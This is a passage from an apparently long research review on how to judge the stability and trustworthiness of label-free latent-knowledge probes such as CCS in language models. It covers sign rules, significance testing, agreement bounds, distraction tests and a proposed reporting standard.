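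### How much the sign rule adds

The sign rule of Burns and colleagues, which reports the better of a probe's two readings, adds little to the accuracy of independent guesses. On 400 questions, the accuracy of such guesses has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so the expected accuracy under the rule is

50 + 2.5 × √(2/π) ≈ 52%

The rule matters more than this small gain might suggest. It raises the accuracy of random probes much more, because a random probe uses one direction for all questions instead of guessing independently on each. The probe may get most questions right if that direction points slightly towards truth, or most of them wrong if it points slightly away.

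Suppose that half of all random probes score 75% on a dataset and the other half score 25%. Their average is 50%, the same as for independent guesses, but their standard deviation is 25 points, which is what independent guessing would give on a test of only four questions. The sign rule then flips the probes that scored 25%, so all of them score 75%.

A random probe is a better baseline than 50% accuracy. If random probes score 75% and CCS scores 80%, training has added 5 points, not 30. Roger measured a random-probe baseline of 75% on some easy datasets, but the original CCS tables do not include one.

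The sign rule can also hide a reversal. Suppose a probe trained on film reviews scores 20% on another dataset. If the researcher chooses the sign again for that dataset, the reported accuracy is 80%. The probe separates true statements from false ones in both datasets, but with opposite signs, so someone without labels for the second dataset would get most of the answers wrong. Choosing the sign once, on the training dataset, would reveal the reversal.

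Papers choose a probe's sign in different ways. Burns and colleagues choose the sign that gives the higher accuracy on the test questions, separately for each run. Schouten and Bloem cannot have done this, because they report accuracies as low as 45%, which this rule would have turned into 55%. Bashkansky and colleagues avoid labels by using the logic of compound sentences to identify the false class, an idea that Burns and colleagues had suggested but not tested.

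### What the significance test covers

Burns and colleagues report that CCS outperforms the models' calibrated answers by 71.2% to 67.2%, and that the difference is significant at the 0.00001 level. Their test starts from the number of independent questions. Nine datasets contributed 400 test questions each and COPA contributed 200, which makes 3,800. The variance of a right-or-wrong score is at most 0.25, so the standard error of the average accuracy is at most

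√(0.25/3,800) ≈ 0.008, or 0.8 percentage points

They were right not to count the same question again for each template and model, because treating all of the roughly 180,000 results as independent would have given a standard error of only 0.12 points. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, describes a similar problem with repeated answers to the same question, where the correct standard error can be more than three times the usual one.

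However, the test treats the accuracy of the models' answers as a known number, although it is also an estimate from the same questions. If the two estimates were independent, the standard error of their difference could be as high as 1.15 points. The 4-point lead would then be about 3.5 standard errors, which is still strong evidence (significant at about the 0.0005 level). The true standard error may well be smaller because both methods answered the same questions.

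The 0.8-point limit also does not apply to every comparison in the paper. The DeBERTa experiment with the answer word before the review (93.7% against 71.6%) used only 400 test reviews, so the standard error of each figure could be up to 2.5 points. The 22-point gap is still large enough for the conclusion to hold.

A more important limit is that the test only covers new questions from the same ten datasets. It says nothing about what would happen with other templates, other seeds or other models. The leads of CCS over the calibrated answers in the five models were:

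| Model | Lead of CCS |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa | −2.2 |
| DeBERTa | 2.2 |
| GPT-J | 5.7 |
| T5 | 12.7 |
| UnifiedQA | 1.7 |

CCS's mean lead over the models' own answers is 4.0 points, but T5 accounts for more than half of the five leads combined. The leads have a standard deviation of 5.6 points and a standard error of 2.5, so a 95% confidence interval for the average lead in similar models would run from about −3 to 11. This interval is only a rough guide because the five models are not a random sample. Still, it shows that a result can be nearly certain for the models in a study without establishing whether CCS would beat a sixth model's answers.

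Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives names to these two kinds of uncertainty. *Data noise* comes from having tested one set of questions instead of another. *Prediction noise* comes from getting different answers to the same question. Wang mainly studies language models that generate a new answer each time, but also counts prompt format and training seeds as sources of prediction noise. In these terms, the significance test of Burns and colleagues covers data noise, and the plots of Farquhar and colleagues show the part of prediction noise that comes from seeds. The total variance is the sum of both kinds:

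total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Wang warns that repeated runs on the same questions miss the data noise entirely. If all twelve probes in the invented example were tested on the same questions, their variance of 275 does not show how the results would change with new ones.

### Why shared questions call for paired comparisons

Testing two templates on the same questions makes it easier to tell whether one is better, as long as the analysis compares them question by question. Suppose a probe gets 284 of 400 questions right (71%) with one template and 296 (74%) with another. If each template had been tested on a separate set of 400 questions, the 3-point difference would have a standard error of about 3.2 points and could easily be due to chance.

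Now suppose that the questions are the same, and that the results differ on only 20 of them. The second template is right on 16 of these and the first on 4. The other 380 questions have no bearing on which is better. For each question, let dᵢ be 1 if only the second template is right, −1 if only the first is right, and 0 otherwise. The paired standard error, as *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives it following Miller (2024), is

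SE = √[ Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ]

where d̄ is the average of the differences and n is the number of questions. This comes to about 1.1 points, so the difference is now 2.7 standard errors and unlikely to be chance. If the results had differed on 100 questions, split 56 to 44, the same 3-point lead would have had a standard error of 2.5 points. The two accuracies alone do not show which of these cases applies, so a paper has to publish the paired result or the individual answers.

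Wang uses HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, to show how much this can matter. For models with an accuracy of about 50%, the smallest detectable difference in an unpaired comparison is about 11 points. Pairing reduces it to 8 points, and averaging over repeated answers as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

The same principle applies to averages over paraphrases. A hard question tends to be hard in every wording, so nine wordings of one question provide much less information than nine separate questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore resamples whole questions, together with all their paraphrases, when it estimates uncertainty.

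### Guidance from other evaluations

Concern about unreported variation predates CCS. In 2021, Bouthillier and colleagues examined variation in machine-learning benchmarks, including the effects of random initialisation and data choice. Sclar and colleagues (2023) later studied prompt formatting and found that it alone could change accuracy by 76 points, according to Messing (2026) in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*.

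*Brittlebench* (2026) applies typos, paraphrases and other alterations to benchmark questions, and uses human annotators and a language model to check that the meaning is unchanged. According to *perturber* (2026), a tool that generates such alterations, accuracy fell by up to 12%, and a single kind of alteration reversed the ranking of two models in 63% of cases. These figures concern models' answers, so they do not show how much a probe's accuracy would change.

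Messing explains why a larger test set does not solve the problem. In a simplified form, the variance of an average accuracy over N questions and V templates is

variance = (question variance)/N + (template variance)/V + (interaction variance)/(NV)

The interaction is the extent to which a template helps on some questions and hurts on others. Adding questions reduces the first and third terms but not the second. A confidence interval that ignores templates therefore narrows as the test grows, while the error from using only one template stays the same. In Messing's simulations, such intervals contained the true value less often as the number of questions increased.

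Templates are sometimes a minor source of error. On MMLU, Messing found accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3% with four prompt wordings. Wording effects contributed only 2.7% of the variance of the average, while the choice of questions contributed about 80%. On a safety benchmark, the largest source was the choice of language model that judged the answers. Messing therefore recommends varying each factor in a small pilot study, then taking more measurements of whichever factor contributes the most variance.

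Researchers also need to decide what an accuracy figure should describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy* from *generalized accuracy*. The trade publication Executive Gov explains the first as performance on a fixed set of questions and the second as performance on a wider population of similar questions. For a probe, the wider population could also include templates and seeds.

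In the invented example, the grand mean of 70% is exact for the twelve probes but very uncertain as an estimate for new templates and seeds. The three template means have a sample standard deviation of 10 points, which gives a standard error of 10/√3, or about 5.8 points. With only three templates, the 95% confidence interval extends about 25 points on either side of the mean.

Researchers can use the same numbers to plan the next experiment. Part of the variance between template means comes from seeds, because each mean averages only four runs. A standard correction gives a variance of about 31 for templates and 277 for seeds. With 24 probes, the expected standard error would be about 4.7 points for three templates with eight seeds each, and about 4.1 points for six templates with four seeds each. Adding templates helps more here, even though seeds vary more, because each new template also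 adds four new runs.

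## How stable should a method be before its results are trusted?

A method should be stable enough that its probes disagree by no more than the error its users can accept. But stable probes can all be wrong in the same way, so a method also has to pass tests that show which feature its probes detect.

### How agreement limits accuracy

Without the correct answers, nobody can measure a probe's accuracy, but anyone can measure how often two probes agree. Suppose two probes answer the same yes/no questions, and a researcher aligns their signs by reversing one probe if they disagree on more than half of the questions. Whenever they still disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. If they agree on a share a of the questions, and both are wrong on a share c, then

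average error = (1 − a)/2 + c

Since c cannot be negative, the average error is at least (1 − a)/2. Two probes that agree on 80% of the questions therefore have an average error of at least 10%. One may be right every time and the other 80% of the time, but we can't tell which is which from their agreement alone.

This limit on average accuracy is weak for two probes. After alignment they agree on at least half of the questions, so the limit is never below 75%, even if both are guessing. More probes give a tighter limit, because on each question the number of wrong probes is at least the size of the minority. If ten probes split five to five, half of them are wrong, whereas averaging the two-probe limit over all 45 pairs would only show that at least 28% are wrong. In the implied-opinion experiment of Farquhar and colleagues, almost half of the 50 CCS probes gave Alice's answers to the company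 questions. The probes' average accuracy on those questions therefore could not be much above one half, and a researcher could have worked this out without any labels.

Agreement between probes provides no information about c. Probes that all follow Alice's stated opinion agree on every question, but they are right only half the time because the experimenters assigned that opinion at random. If all the probes detect truth but have the sign reversed, they agree on every question and get every answer wrong.

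A method must be stable before its results can be trusted, but stability is not enough. An unstable method can still produce accurate probes. On the entailment bank set, at least half of Schouten and Bloem's CCS runs did well and others failed, but someone without labels would need a reason to pick one of the good ones. A majority vote would probably have worked there, but it fails when most of the probes follow the same wrong feature.

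### Are stable answers more often correct?

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, tested whether stability predicts correctness within a model. They changed the wording, format, context or language of 4,411 questions and recorded the activation just before the model answered. They removed any shift shared by all the questions, then divided the remaining change by the typical distance between the activations for two different questions of the same type. If the result is d, the stability score is 1/(1 + d). A score of 0.5 means the new version moved the activation as far as switching to a different question typically would.

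The test covered only questions that a model had answered correctly in their original form. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy under a kind of change that the stability score did not include was 83.8% on stable questions and 66.3% on unstable ones. The other models showed the same pattern. Stability can therefore help rank one model's answers by reliability. But the test does not show that stable errors are rare, because it excluded questions that the model had originally answered wrongly.

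The scores are much less useful for comparing models. On the mathematics questions, Gemma-3-1B answered 2.2% correctly and had a stability score of 0.684, while the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 answered 75.6% correctly and had a score of 0.565.

### Which changes should matter?

A method should give the same answers with any seed, because the seed contains no information about the questions. A stray comma in the prompt should not change the answers either, although Haller and colleagues found that typos and similar changes can degrade the model's own representation. New evidence in the prompt can change the model's judgement, and the probe's answers should then change too.

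*Truth-value judgment in language models* provides a way to measure whether context affects a probe as it should. In one example, the hypothesis is "In New York, days are shortest in December" and the premise is "December is during the winter for New York". The *premise effect* is the change in the hypothesis's probability when the prompt affirms the premise first. The researchers then replace the premise with random characters or with an irrelevant premise, and divide the size of each resulting change by the size of the premise effect. Both ratios should be zero.

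Suppose the probability is 0.50 for the hypothesis alone, 0.80 after the premise and 0.62 after random characters. The premise effect is 0.30 and the effect of random characters is 0.12, so the ratio for random characters is 0.12/0.30 = 0.4. The table gives average ratios for Llama-2-7b on science questions, using each probe's most accurate layer, and accuracy on hypotheses that follow an affirmed premise. Contrast-consistent reflection (CCR) is a label-free method related to CCS that looks for a boundary across which the two activations of a pair are mirror images. The mean-difference probe uses the direction from the average false activation to the average true one.

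| Method | Training texts | Accuracy | Ratio for random characters | Ratio for other premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own output | None | 80% | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| CCR | Hypotheses alone | 63% | 1.04 | 1.22 |
| CCR | With premises | 87% | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Logistic regression | Hypotheses alone | 93% | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Logistic regression | With premises | 96% | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Mean difference | Hypotheses alone | 89% | 0.68 | 0.79 |
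| Mean difference | With premises | 89% | 0.51 | 0.61 |

When trained on hypotheses alone, the logistic-regression probe was 93% accurate, yet random characters moved its estimates about as much as relevant premises did. A probe can therefore be highly accurate but seriously unstable. Training with premises roughly halved the effect of random characters relative to that of relevant premises, which suggests that much of the problem came from the unfamiliar input format. The last column is harder to interpret because the other premises came from a list of potentially relevant sentences, and some may have legitimately changed the estimates.

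How a probe should respond to a denied premise is also open to debate. If the prompt states that the winter premise is incorrect, the probe's estimate could fall, in line with the prompt. It could also stay the same as when the prompt affirms the premise, in line with the model's own view that December is in winter. The researchers accept either behaviour and score them separately. A standard for stability therefore has to specify whether the estimate should assume the prompt is true or reflect the model's own judgement of it.

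One paper left CCS out of its main results because the method did not consistently reach a good minimum on the paper's data, and its directions varied considerably from layer to layer. CCR converged more reliably and had similar accuracy.

Other work also finds that relevant context has more influence than irrelevant context, as it should. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) measured how context changes the vector separating true from false statements in four models. Relevant context changed the vector more than random context did in most cases, though the paper compared the two only at the final layer.

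*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) tests a belief against every other statement that the model does not reject. It uses a supervised probe to sort statements into true, false and undecided. It then applies the probe to sentences of the form "Given x, P" and calculates the share of statements x, among those labelled true or undecided, for which the support for P stays above a threshold. The typical share was 0.88 for city locations, 0.74 for word meanings and 0.71 for medical uses.

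They also challenged the models repeatedly in conversation. Among beliefs with similar initial probabilities, the less stable ones changed more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. A low stability score can reflect a real conflict in what the model represents, rather than an error in the probe. For example, if a model represents both "Oslo is in Norway" and "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, support for the first should fall when the prompt assumes the second.

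### Testing for the wrong feature

Farquhar and colleagues propose modifying the prompts and scoring the probe twice, once against the correct answers and once against a feature that is not knowledge. In their tests, that feature was the random word or Alice's opinion.

The second score needs no labels for the original questions, because the experimenter decides which text contains which distraction. If the distraction is random, a probe for truth should match it on about half of the questions. With 400 questions, chance alone would rarely move this figure outside 45% to 55%, so a match of 80% would show that the probe has found the distraction. Someone with a set of unanswerable questions could run this test on them. But passing the test only rules out the distractions that were tried, and a character's implied opinion is harder to insert at random than a word.

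*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* recommends random probes as a baseline for accuracy. They can also serve as a baseline for agreement. If two random probes are each 75% accurate and their errors are independent, they agree on 62.5% of the questions (0.75² + 0.25²), so 65% agreement between trained probes would be unimpressive. Researchers can measure the agreement between random probes directly, without labels.

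Canavan and colleagues test whether methods still work under three conditions that are likely in real tasks: prominent features other than truth, unbalanced training data and questions with no definite answer. One of their datasets contains sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious. When 99% or all of the training sequences were safe, the only method with an AUROC above 0.75 was a probe trained on labelled number comparisons, which reached 0.87 in Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 in the 8B model. This probe never trains on the command sequences, so its result in the 8B model is stable when their balance changes, but it is still poor.

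In their mixture of mathematics solutions and political statements, they measured the share of the variance in the scores that came from the mathematics. A share of 50% would mean the method was equally confident about both. Every label-free method, and every method trained on easier labelled questions, stayed below 60%, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics.

They also tested two possible improvements. One was to combine many probes. The other was to train a single probe on the CCS loss for the hard task and on labels for an easier one, so that the labels would rule out features irrelevant to truth. Both sometimes helped, but neither did reliably.

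Tests can also check whether the model uses the feature that a probe detects. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) lists four requirements for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Use means that the model relies on the representation to produce its output. Agreement between probes is no evidence of use, because several probes can detect a feature that the model computes but doesn't use.

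*Truth-value judgment in language models* comes close to testing whether a model uses the direction a probe finds. The researchers moved the representation of a premise in Llama-2-13b towards "false" along that direction and measured the estimated probability of a hypothesis that follows from the premise. The probability fell by up to about 10 percentage points, so the direction affects how the model processes later sentences. The logistic-regression direction had a smaller effect than those from CCR and the mean difference, so high accuracy does not guarantee a large causal effect. However, the researchers measured the change with a probe along the same direction, which is weaker evidence than a change in the model's answers would be.

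### Checking opposite statements

CCS training makes a probe consistent between "Yes" and "No" after one statement, but not between two opposite statements. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, introduce two measures for this. They pair a safe statement, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields", with a harmful one, "Women are too emotional to lead", and add "Yes" and "No" to each. Write s⁺ and s⁻ for the probe's outputs on the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and h⁺ and h⁻ for its outputs on the harmful one. The measures are

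Polar Consistency = ½ [(s⁺ − h⁻)² + (s⁻ − h⁺)²] × sign(s⁺ − h⁺) × sign(h⁻ − s⁻)

Contradiction Index = s⁺h⁺ + s⁻h⁻

(The published formula misprints the last sign as zero, but the accompanying text defines it as above.) A probe that accepts the safe statement should reject the harmful one, so s⁺ should be close to h⁻, and s⁻ close to h⁺. The ideal Polar Consistency is therefore near zero. It becomes negative when the "Yes" and "No" versions favour different statements. The Contradiction Index is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both.

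The first four rows of the table are examples from Sadiekh and colleagues. The last two apply the formulas to probes that give the same output for every text.

| Case | s⁺ | h⁺ | s⁻ | h⁻ | Polar Consistency | Contradiction Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Accepts the harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
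| Inverted | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
| No clear preference | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probe that accepts the harmful statement scores almost as well as one that accepts the safe statement, so the measures have the same sign ambiguity as CCS. A probe that always outputs 0 would get the best possible value on both measures, so they are informative only for probes that also have a low consistency loss.

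Sadiekh and colleagues applied the measures to 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters, averaging over ten CCS runs. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" in pairs that differed by a negation. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the replacement changed Polar Consistency by an average of 0.274 and the Contradiction Index by an average of 0.322. Switching between negated and mixed sets of pairs changed them by only 0.030 and 0.073.

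The measures thus respond more to a meaningful "not" than to the style of the pair. But removing "not" leaves two nearly identical statements, which a probe for almost any feature would score similarly. The control shows that the probes respond to negation, but not whether they detect harm, truth or something else.

This comparison also covers only layers where the probe was at least 62.5% accurate, and identifying those layers requires labels. About half of the layers in the larger models met this condition, compared with 19% in the smaller ones. Even where accuracy was at least 75%, the median Contradiction Index was 0.41, not far below the 0.50 that a probe would get by always outputting 0.5.

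### A candidate standard

No single paper proposes the following standard. It is a synthesis of the checks above and the reporting problems that earlier studies revealed.

1. **Fix the choices in advance.** Researchers choose the layer, token, normalisation, number of runs and sign rule before looking at test accuracy, and state which of these choices used labels.
2. **Show every seed.** A mean can hide a split between good probes and bad ones.
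3. **Hold out templates.** Each template takes a turn as the test wording while the probe trains on the others.
4. **Test several model families.** At least one should be of the kind on which people intend to use the method.
5. **Report the worst case beside the mean.** This applies to templates, seeds and models.
6. **Add distractions.** Researchers score the probe against the distraction as well as the correct answers.
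7. **Include random and supervised probes.** They provide a floor and a ceiling on the same activations.

Reporting the result for every seed takes little space. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), which probes models for syntax, reports the accuracy of all three seeds in a table. For one Gemma model, they are 60.4%, 47.9% and 62.5%. The mean of 56.9% alone would suggest a weak probe, without showing that one of the three seeds was below chance.

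*Evaluating Latent Knowledge Stability in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) varies questions in five ways, including paraphrase, translation and the order of the options. It leaves out each kind of change in turn and tests whether the stability score from the other four predicts accuracy on the one left out. Researchers could test a probe in a similar way, training it on all but one template and testing it on the one left out, for each template in turn.

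A worst-case result is meaningful only alongside the number of runs, because more runs are more likely to include a failure. If 5% of seeds fail, ten runs have a 40% chance of including a failure, and fifty runs have a 92% chance. Even if all thirty runs succeed, as they did on the statements about cities, the true failure rate could be as high as 9.5% at the 95% confidence level.

The table applies the standard to CCS as Burns and colleagues published it, with relevant findings from later work.

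| Requirement | Met in the original paper? | Later findings |
|---|---|---|
| Choices fixed in advance | Partly: the last layer was the default, but test labels set the sign | Text after the answer made CCS much less accurate at GPT-J's last layer |
| Every seed | No: only the run with the lowest loss out of ten | 49% to 90% across seeds on SNLI |
| Held-out templates | Not in the main results: CCS trained on every test template | Refitted probes scored 66% to 76% with three wordings of CommonClaim |
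| Several model families | Yes: six models, though only one was decoder-only | Good on sentiment but poor on COPA and RTE in Llama-2-7b |
| Worst case | No: means and template spread | Worst seed 48%, median 93% on the entailment bank set |
| Distractions | Partly: a misleading prefix, with no score for a competing feature | Many probes followed random words or Alice's opinion |
| Baselines | Partly: supervised but not random probes | Random probes averaged 75% on some easy datasets |

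The original paper meets one requirement fully and three partly. This is a minor shortcoming in a first demonstration, which was meant to show that label-free probing could work at all, and the paper tested more models than many of its successors did. The more serious problem is that CCS did badly on several of these requirements when other researchers tested it, so more complete reporting alone would not have made the method trustworthy.

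### Should there be a numerical threshold?

A fixed threshold would make methods easier to compare and would stop researchers from deciding afterwards how much variation is acceptable. The agreement limit gives a principled way to set one. If a user can accept an average error of e, two probes must agree on at least 1 − 2e of the questions. That means at least 90% agreement for an error of 5%, and 98% for an error of 1%.

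But agreement can be high for bad reasons. If "No" is the right answer to 95% of the questions, two probes that each answer "No" 95% of the time, independently of each other, will agree on 90.5% of them. A closed-form method passes any threshold for seeds because its result doesn't depend on a seed, and a researcher can pass a threshold for templates by choosing wordings that hardly differ. Disagreement is also more likely on questions near the limit of a model's knowledge, so a strict threshold could reject a method just because it was tested on hard questions.

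*Knowing Is Not Telling* (2026) used a strict stability threshold to test whether the order of "Yes" and "No" in the instruction affected models' answers. The study ran each of 396 combinations of model, language and yes/no question three times and kept only the 331 that gave the same answer every time. When the order was reversed, 99.1% of these kept their answer. The threshold removed ordinary random variation from the comparison, but it also limited the result to questions with stable answers. It excluded 2% of the questions for one combination of model and language and 28% for another.

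Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad set a separate threshold for each model and subject, equal to the lowest probability of truth among the statements that the probe classifies as true. This adapts to differences between models, but a single weakly supported belief can lower the threshold for all the others.

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a representation can meet their requirements to a greater or lesser degree, which also counts against a single threshold for trusting a method. A numerical threshold is still useful for rejecting methods, because too much disagreement between probes guarantees errors. But passing it is not a reason to accept a method, because no level of agreement limits the share of questions that all the probes get wrong.

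### How the demand depends on the use

Exploratory research needs no minimum level of stability, as long as the researchers report the variation. They usually have labels, and an unstable result can be informative. On COPA, for example, disagreement between seeds and a flat spectrum led Schouten and Bloem to find that sentiment competes with the correct answer. To claim that a model represents something linearly, researchers need only one direction that works on new data, provided they account for how many directions they tried.

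If a company uses several probes to flag false statements by a model, and people check the cases where the probes disagree, they also need to check a random sample of the answers on which the probes agree. Suppose the probes agree on 80% of questions. The error rate among those answers is 2.5% (2/80) if the probes are jointly wrong on 2% of all questions, and 20% (16/80) if they are jointly wrong on 16%. The amount of disagreement is the same in both cases, so it can't show which error rate applies. If a random sample of 300 answers on which the probes agree contains no errors, the error rate among all such answers is probably below 1%.

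This works only if people can recognise errors and if the sample resembles the cases that matter. Malicious commands may be so rare that a random sample of 300 contains none. Canavan and colleagues' tests on command sequences are close to this situation. A probe with an AUROC of 0.75 might help reviewers decide what to read first, but it would miss too much if used without reviewers.

When nobody can check the answers, stability alone is not enough to justify trusting a method. The probes should first meet the whole candidate standard on questions that people can check, and those questions should contain the difficulties expected in the real task. Canavan and colleagues recommend evaluation datasets of this kind because ordinary benchmarks are likely to overstate a method's performance. The probes should then agree on the uncheckable questions too, and their answers should not change when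 distractions are inserted into those questions. Probes that pass all these tests could still be tracking a feature such as "what experts believe", which could match the truth on every checkable question and differ from it only on the others. None of the methods that Canavan and colleagues tested did well reliably under any of their three conditions, so none of them yet justifies relying on answers that nobody can check.
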